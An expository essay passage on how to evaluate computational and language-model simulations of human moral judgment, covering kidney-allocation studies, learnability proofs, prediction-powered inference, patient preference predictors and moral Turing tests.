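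These experiments are better evidence than a further gain in accuracy would be, because the researchers said in advance which judgments would differ. The reasons for the differences are less certain. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who don't know they are doing wrong. But participants might blame the adult for leading the child into the road, which would produce the same result. A dilemma in which the adult and the child are strangers might help distinguish these explanations. The network cannot distinguish them, because it only showed where the theory was failing.

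### What people say they are doing

Researchers can also ask people how they reach a verdict. Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty Americans, asking them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. Each person discussed which facts about patients matter and then explained their choices in three pairwise comparisons.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. After hearing that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, some counted waiting time only once it had reached that range. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Others weighted a feature differently depending on the rest of the case, for example by counting a patient's children only if the patient was young.

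The participants also differed in how they combined features when a choice was hard. Some gave each patient points and added them up. Others went down a list of priorities, such as years of life gained and then dependents, and stopped at the first big difference between the patients. Six of the twenty said they were unsure of some of their judgments, and four changed their minds about whether a feature should count at all.

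A linear model does not describe most of these processes. It gives each feature the same weight regardless of the other features, so it cannot represent someone who counts a patient's children only if the patient is young. It also cannot represent thresholds. Keswani and colleagues conclude that such models do not capture how people reason about moral decisions.

Linear models can predict people's choices well even when people don't decide by adding up weighted factors. Suppose someone choosing which of two patients should get a kidney looks first at years of life, then at dependents, then at waiting time, and lets the first difference decide. A linear model that gives 4 points for an advantage in years, 2 for dependents and 1 for waiting time will make the same choices, because 2 and 1 together can't outweigh 4. This may be partly why logistic regression predicted real people's kidney choices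 almost as well as the rule-based model of Cousins and colleagues.

But people's accounts of their own reasoning may be wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and then look for reasons to support them. The interviews give some support for this. One participant explained their choice of patient by saying, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Another said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found that they affected a later choice. The setting may also have encouraged tidy rules, since people on an imaginary committee have reason to sound consistent. Some participants confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect considerations that people didn't mention.

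A stated reason can be tested. If someone says that only having dependents matters, not how many, then changing one patient's dependents from one to three should leave that person's choices the same. Three comparisons per person were too few for such tests. The thresholds do have some independent support, because the model of Cousins and colleagues used only choices and still identified a participant who treated one dependent much like two. Self-reports are therefore a good source of hypotheses about how people judge, but those hypotheses still need testing. A rule that someone made up after a choice may still guide that person's later choices.

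### Can a machine learn human judgment from behaviour alone?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that choosing a better model would not solve the problem. They claim to prove that no practical method can learn from examples of human behaviour to behave like a human in general. Schröder and colleagues cited this proof against Centaur.

The argument grants its opponents a great deal. It assumes that thinking is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a human exists. An imaginary engineer gets unlimited, error-free samples of what people do in different situations, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is very low. The engineer only needs a reasonable chance of finding a program $A$ that does slightly better than guessing:

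$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of those a human might show in $s$, and $n$ is the amount of information needed to describe a situation. If one in four possible behaviours is human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The program must beat that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$ that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

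The next step of the proof uses a puzzle that another computer scientist, Shuichi Hirahara, had already shown to be intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow explosively with the size of the problem. For example, a method whose steps double with each extra unit of information needs about a million steps for twenty units and more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred. In the puzzle, someone receives a stream of questions with answers and must decide whether a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than chance, given a promise that one of the two is true. If the engineer's method worked, one could solve the puzzle by running it on the stream and checking whether the resulting program beat chance on new questions. Since no practical method can solve the puzzle, the engineer's method can't exist either.

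The theorem implies little about models of a narrow domain. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable for very simple situations, and that machines can play chess, where the board and rules are fixed. Moral Machine dilemmas are similarly limited, and models predict people's judgments about them better than chance. The argument applies to the plan of building separate models of judgments about cars, kidneys, promises and so on, and then joining them into a model of all moral judgment. If building and joining the parts were both practical, building the whole would be practical too, which would contradict the theorem.

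Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof starts with data about human behaviour but ends by requiring a method that works on any data an efficient process could generate. Human behaviour is much more regular than such data need be. He points out that the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, although that task is easy to learn. Learning methods succeed because their built-in assumptions suit a particular kind of data, and the proof doesn't rule out assumptions that suit human behaviour.

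One possible repair is to find human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, a hospital might break ties between patients by running their names through a secret code, and no amount of data would let a machine predict the results. But nobody would count the machine's inability to predict them as a failure to model moral judgment. Guerzhoy says that a successful repair would have to show that the unlearnable part is interesting in itself. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is possible.

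Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against van Rooij and colleagues' theorem as a claim about human behaviour, but it does not affect the point about explanation they make in the same paper. They reject makeism, the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. Even with a flawless copy of a person's moral judgment, researchers would still have to work out how the copy reaches its verdicts.

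### Evidence beyond accuracy

Mistakes can reveal how people reach their answers in ways that correct answers don't. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2021), which is about how people learn, makes reproducing the pattern and variety of human errors one of six criteria for a theory. Moral judgments have no agreed correct answers, but people do depart from their own usual verdicts. Suppose patient A has the advantage in years of life and patient B has the other two advantages. In the linear model with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the total is $4-2-1=1$, so under the logistic rule the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. If A has all three advantages, the total is 7 and the figure is 99.9%. Someone who goes down a list of priorities and stops at years of life should be equally consistent in both cases. Asking each question several times could therefore show which process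 a person uses, even though both predict the same usual choice.

Researchers can also interfere with the process of judgment. Kanwal and colleagues cite findings that adults who judge while doing another demanding task rely less on intentions and more on outcomes, as young children do. If weighing intentions is a separate and effortful step, distraction should make people harsher on accidental harm and more lenient towards failed attempts to harm. A model fitted only to undistracted people's answers has no input for distraction. Refitting it to distracted people's answers would restore its accuracy but wouldn't show why their answers had changed.

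Altering a familiar case can distinguish between principles that give the same verdict on the original. If people object to pushing the man off the footbridge only because it uses him as a means, they should object just as strongly to dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. If they object only to killing with one's own hands, they should accept the trapdoor. When Joshua Greene and colleagues tested such cases in 2009, many more people accepted the trapdoor than the push. But using physical force made little difference when the death was a side effect. Neither principle explains these judgments by itself, and a model that had learned only the verdicts on the two original cases could not have revealed this.

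The setting in which people judge a moral dilemma can matter as much as the details of the story. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites work by Francis and colleagues in which people's judgments about trolley cases differed dramatically when the situation was more lifelike. The follow-up experiments by Agrawal and colleagues kept the website's format, so they did not test whether the same principles hold outside it. A good explanation should predict which features of a lifelike situation will change people's judgments, and in which direction.

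## What standard should a moral simulator meet for each use?

A model can be useful without explaining how people make moral judgments. How accurate it must be, and about what, depends on what it is used for. A researcher checking whether a survey question makes sense can tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable in a program that decides who gets a kidney.

| Use | What the system must predict | A fair test | Cost of an error |
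|---|---|---|---|
| Piloting study materials | Which scenarios will confuse people, and which changes will shift their judgments | Run the study on people, including a few versions that the pilot rejected | A wasted study, or a good idea that nobody tests |
| Replacing or supplementing participants | The average, spread or effect that the study is meant to measure | Compare with a random sample of human answers to the same questions | A false finding that other researchers rely on |
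| Standing in for a person who cannot answer | That person's own judgment | Hide the answers of people who can still give them, and compare the system with the crowd baseline and with relatives | A decision against the wishes of someone who can't object |
| Guiding automated decisions | What the people affected judge, or what they would judge if better informed | Predict judgments before giving people more information, then collect them | The same mistake in every similar case |

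### Piloting a study

In a pilot, a researcher tries many versions of a study on a language model and gives only the promising ones to people. This is the least demanding use, because people still provide the evidence. Models also seem fairly good at one part of piloting, since GPT-5 could largely predict which moral scenarios people would find confusing.

Models are less reliable at predicting which versions will have an effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects with the right direction and statistical significance. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

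Suppose a researcher has a hundred rewordings of a dilemma, and ten of them change people's judgments. A model with those two rates would flag about eight of those ten and 75 of the other ninety. Only about one in ten of the flagged rewordings would change people's judgments, which is no better than picking at random. This is a pessimistic reading, because the two rates are the highest that any model reached and may come from different models. Some of the human studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

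A pilot is more useful if researchers rank the versions and test the top few on people, because a ranking doesn't depend on the predicted effects being the right size. The ranking will still be rough. In four experiments on social interactions such as bargaining, simulations by Manning and colleagues predicted the right direction for ten of twelve effects, and both misses were among the smaller effects. Models also do worse on sensitive topics. In the test by Cui and colleagues, the share of main effects that a model reproduced dropped from 77% to 42% for studies on subjects like race and gender, so pilots of moral scenarios may also be less reliable.

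A bad pilot can also cause errors that nobody notices. The human study will reveal the mistake if the model ranks a version too high, but a version dropped because the model ranked it too low is never tested on people. Testing a few of the dropped versions on people would show how often this happens. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories routinely publish how they used models in a pilot alongside the human results, so that others can see how far to trust such rankings.

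### Replacing participants

A study without human participants needs much stronger evidence, and good average accuracy is not enough. Suppose 60% of religious people and 40% of non-religious people object to assisted dying, and a model predicts 65% and 35%. If the groups are equally large, the model gets the overall figure of 50% right and is off by only five points in each group, but it predicts a gap of 30 points between the groups instead of 20. With 5,000 simulated people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28 to 32 points, so the researcher would be very confident in an estimate that is 10 points too high.

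The model's errors cause trouble because they are related to religion, the subject of the study. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but analyses that treated its labels as human data gave badly biased estimates. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A researcher can safely replace participants with a model only if they know that its errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who knew this would hardly need the simulation.

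### A few human answers and many simulated ones

Supplementing human answers with a model's predictions is safer than replacing them. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat human answers as the standard and the model's predictions as extra observations that may be uninformative. They combine the two with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses the human answers to correct the model's errors.

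Suppose a researcher wants to know how a large survey panel would rate a nurse who lies to comfort a dying patient, on a scale from −4 to +4. The researcher asks 200 randomly chosen members. A language model then predicts the ratings of those 200 people and 20,000 other members from a short description of each person. The numbers are invented.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The 200 people's own answers | −0.6 |
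| The model's predictions for the same 200 people | −1.5 |
| The model's predictions for the 20,000 others | −1.8 |

The simulated average of −1.8 is precise but biased, because the model was 0.9 points too harsh on the people whose answers are known. Adding 0.9 to −1.8 gives −0.9. The general formula is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{human}} - \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{same people}} - \bar f_{\text{others}}\right)$$

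where $\bar Y$ is an average of human answers and each $\bar f$ is an average of predictions. With $\lambda = 1$, this is −0.6 − (−1.5 + 1.8) = −0.9, the same result. The predictions suggest that the 200 people happen to be 0.3 points more lenient than the rest of the panel, and the formula adjusts their average accordingly. The number $\lambda$ controls how much of this adjustment to make. If the model is a poor guide to who is lenient, the best $\lambda$ is close to zero, and the estimate stays near the human average of −0.6.

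A constant error in the model's predictions doesn't change the estimate. If every prediction were two points lower, both averages in the brackets would fall by two and the estimate would still be −0.9. Over many random samples, the difference in the brackets averages out to zero, so the adjustment doesn't bias the estimate. This requires that both groups come from the same population and that the model's training didn't include the answers. If the 200 were volunteers from a philosophy forum, the method in this simple form would not correct for that. Even when both conditions hold, the estimate from a single sample can differ from the true value.

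How much the predictions help depends on their correlation $\rho$ with people's answers. With $n$ human answers, $N$ additional predictions and the best choice of $\lambda$, the estimate is as precise as one from this many people:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}}$$

For a single scenario, $\rho$ is the correlation across people, so a model that predicts the same rating for everyone adds nothing. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of about 0.2 across people, which would make the 200 answers as informative as about 208. Even a predictor that reached the noise ceiling of 0.81 for sacrificial dilemmas would make them only as informative as about 570.

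Broska and colleagues tried the method on moral dilemmas. Hullman and colleagues report that, in that study, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would give. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of predictions would have raised the figure only to about 11,400. Krsteski and colleagues found similar gains, of up to 14%, when they added predictions to 100 human answers from two large social surveys.

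Whether a gain of this size is worthwhile depends on the prices of human decisions and predictions. If a human decision costs a dollar and a prediction costs a cent, the 110,000 predictions cost $1,100 and replace 1,275 human decisions, which saves $175. At a tenth of a cent per prediction, the saving is $1,165. *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software, published in July 2026, for experiments of this kind. The software can calculate how to divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

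### Why not just use the human data?

Schröder and colleagues repeat an objection from a 2024 paper by Harding and colleagues. Even if a model nearly always answered as people do, researchers would need human data to confirm that it had done so in their own study, and they could then use that data instead.

Simulated answers seem to add little to a small study of a few scenarios, because the human sample needed to measure the model's bias may already answer the question. Hullman and colleagues concede that adding simulated answers may not be worth the trouble when it does. They see a better case for adding them when precision matters a great deal and participants are expensive, as in research on health interventions.

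The objection is weaker when there are far more scenarios than anyone could put to people. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton, who define a set of scenarios by varying their features in every combination. They collect human answers to a random sample from the set, then measure the model's accuracy on scenarios that they did not use to choose its prompts. Suppose a model predicts the majority choice in 75% of 500 randomly drawn car dilemmas. Its accuracy on the whole set is then probably between 71% and 79%, even if the set contains 26 million dilemmas. Because the sample is random, this holds even if the model has memorised some of the dilemmas. Researchers could therefore use the human answers to 500 dilemmas to judge how far to trust the model's predictions for millions of others, which they could not get from those answers alone. The accuracy estimate would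 not apply to dilemmas outside the set, such as choices between kidney patients.

### Standing in for one person

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors often ask a relative to predict what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' answers about hypothetical treatments with the guesses of relatives or other surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

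In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues found that the crowd baseline, the most common preference, predicted older patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as the patients' chosen surrogates did. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar patients say they want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on texts by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts and medical records. They argued that such a system was feasible and desirable, but did not test one against patients' own answers.

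This research is about treatment wishes, not moral judgments in general. A woman who would refuse a ventilator for herself may not think it wrong for other people to accept one. The 68% is therefore not a suitable benchmark for predicting moral judgments. To get a suitable benchmark, researchers could ask people to judge a set of moral cases, have their relatives guess the answers, and compare the relatives' accuracy with that of the system and the crowd baseline on the same cases.

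Overall accuracy would still be too crude a standard. A program that always predicts "yes" could be right about most patients and wrong about every one who would refuse. A hospital would need separate figures for how often the system's predictions would lead to unwanted treatment and how often they would lead to withholding treatment the patient wants, since one mistake may be much worse than the other. A system should also have to predict better than the crowd does on questions unlike those it has already seen answered. Hundreds of earlier answers did little to improve the digital twins' predictions on such questions.

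Even a good result would come from testing predictions on people who can answer. Illness might change what someone wants, and patients who can no longer communicate cannot confirm the prediction.

### What people would judge if they knew more

Another difficulty with using people's moral judgments to guide automated decisions is that the judgments people now express may not be the right ones to follow. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. A system that predicted his choice perfectly would reproduce the effects of his grogginess, incomplete information, and any favoritism.

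Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the system should predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They don't think this imposes an outside standard, because people already criticise one another for judging out of ignorance, confusion or bias. They compare this kind of prediction to US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall's claim that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They say a 1976 study confirmed his claim.

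To build such a system for kidneys, they would ask the public and medical staff which facts about a patient should affect the decision and which should not. They would fit a model to people's choices between patients, using only the facts that people consider relevant, and then correct it in three ways:

- **Ignorance.** Give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change.
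- **Confusion.** Describe patients by three, six or nine features, and look for features that carry great weight only in the longer descriptions.
- **Bias.** Hide features such as race, then check whether otherwise similar Black and white patients get kidneys equally often. They might not, because a postcode can reveal someone's race.

It is hard to test a system that predicts what people would judge if they were fully informed, rational and impartial. Nobody is, so there are no held-out answers to compare with the predictions. If the system disagrees with people's current choices, it may have corrected their mistakes or made one of its own. Accuracy on current choices can't show which, because a system that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce the biases in those choices.

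Researchers can test parts of the prediction. Suppose 60% of people would choose patient A to receive a kidney, and the system predicts that 45% would do so after learning that A's body is likely to reject it. The researchers can tell a new group about the rejection risk and ask who should get the kidney. If 46% choose A, the system has predicted the effect of that fact to within one percentage point.

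Combining such corrections is harder, partly because fixing one fault can cause another. A description with nine features is more informative than one with three, but also more confusing. If people stop giving weight to a patient's children when they read the longer description, they may be overwhelmed, or they may have a good reason, such as having noticed that the patient was convicted of child abuse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion may be hard to distinguish from such effects of context, and that they have not tried all of their proposed tests.

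What counts as a bias is also partly a moral question. Most survey participants agreed that race, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, but they disagreed about criminal records and dependents. If one designer removes the influence of criminal records as a prejudice and another keeps it as a legitimate reason, their systems will choose different patients, and measuring accuracy cannot show which designer is right.

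The difficulty matters less if the system only offers a second opinion, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg intend. A surgeon whose choice differs from the system's prediction would stop to think, or consult the ethics committee if there was time. A hospital could test this use by asking surgeons to review their night-time decisions once they are rested and have read the charts. These later judgments wouldn't be ideal, but the hospital could collect them. If the system predicts them better than the surgeons' night-time choices do, its warnings are worth having.

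People also have views about whether a machine should decide at all. Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty Americans about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, but seventeen wanted it used cautiously, with considerable human oversight, so a fully automated system could match their judgments about patients perfectly and still go against what most of them wanted.

### Moral Turing tests

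Some researchers judge a simulation by whether people can tell its answers from human ones. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of this test in 2000. They also suggested a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are morally better, because people might recognize a machine by its answers being better than a person's.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave both the original and the comparative test to GPT-4, a model from 2023. They had undergraduates and the model explain why ten acts, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, were or were not wrong. They paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's and showed the ten pairs to 286 American adults, without saying that a machine had written any of the answers. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, because participants rated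 its answers as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more. It failed the original test, because once participants learned that each pair contained one computer-written answer, the typical participant identified it in seven of the ten pairs.

The later study, *A moral Turing test*, used sixty scenarios and two older GPT-3.5 models. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct identification. They were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, both above chance but below 75%. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the older model's answers to be shorter and contain typing errors, detection fell below 60% on dilemmas like the footbridge case. The rewriting made the answers look more human without giving the model any new information about what people think.

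People's preference for a model's answers was just as poor a guide to how well the model predicted theirs. On the same kind of dilemma, participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with people's, even though that model endorsed sacrificing someone less often than people did. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier paper on this research, describes human and model judgments as misaligned. Participants also tended to agree less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. Style may matter too, since *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) attributes the high ratings of models' answers to how they are written.

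An invented example shows why neither result measures accuracy. Suppose 70 out of 100 people think an act is wrong and 30 think it acceptable. One model always answers "wrong" and gives eloquent reasons. Another answers "wrong" 70% of the time and "acceptable" 30% of the time, in stilted prose. Judges who see one answer at a time may well take the first model for a person, because most people give the same answer, and they may prefer its reasons. They would easily recognize the second as a machine by its prose, although its answers match the population's.

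The result of a Turing test also depends on who wrote the human answers. Aharoni and colleagues chose the best answers from 68 students, so a model that wrote like the average student would probably have lost, even though it would have been the better model for a researcher who wanted to simulate those students. Such tests can help when a study needs simulated participants to write realistic explanations, but the researcher would still have to check separately how the model's verdicts compare with people's.
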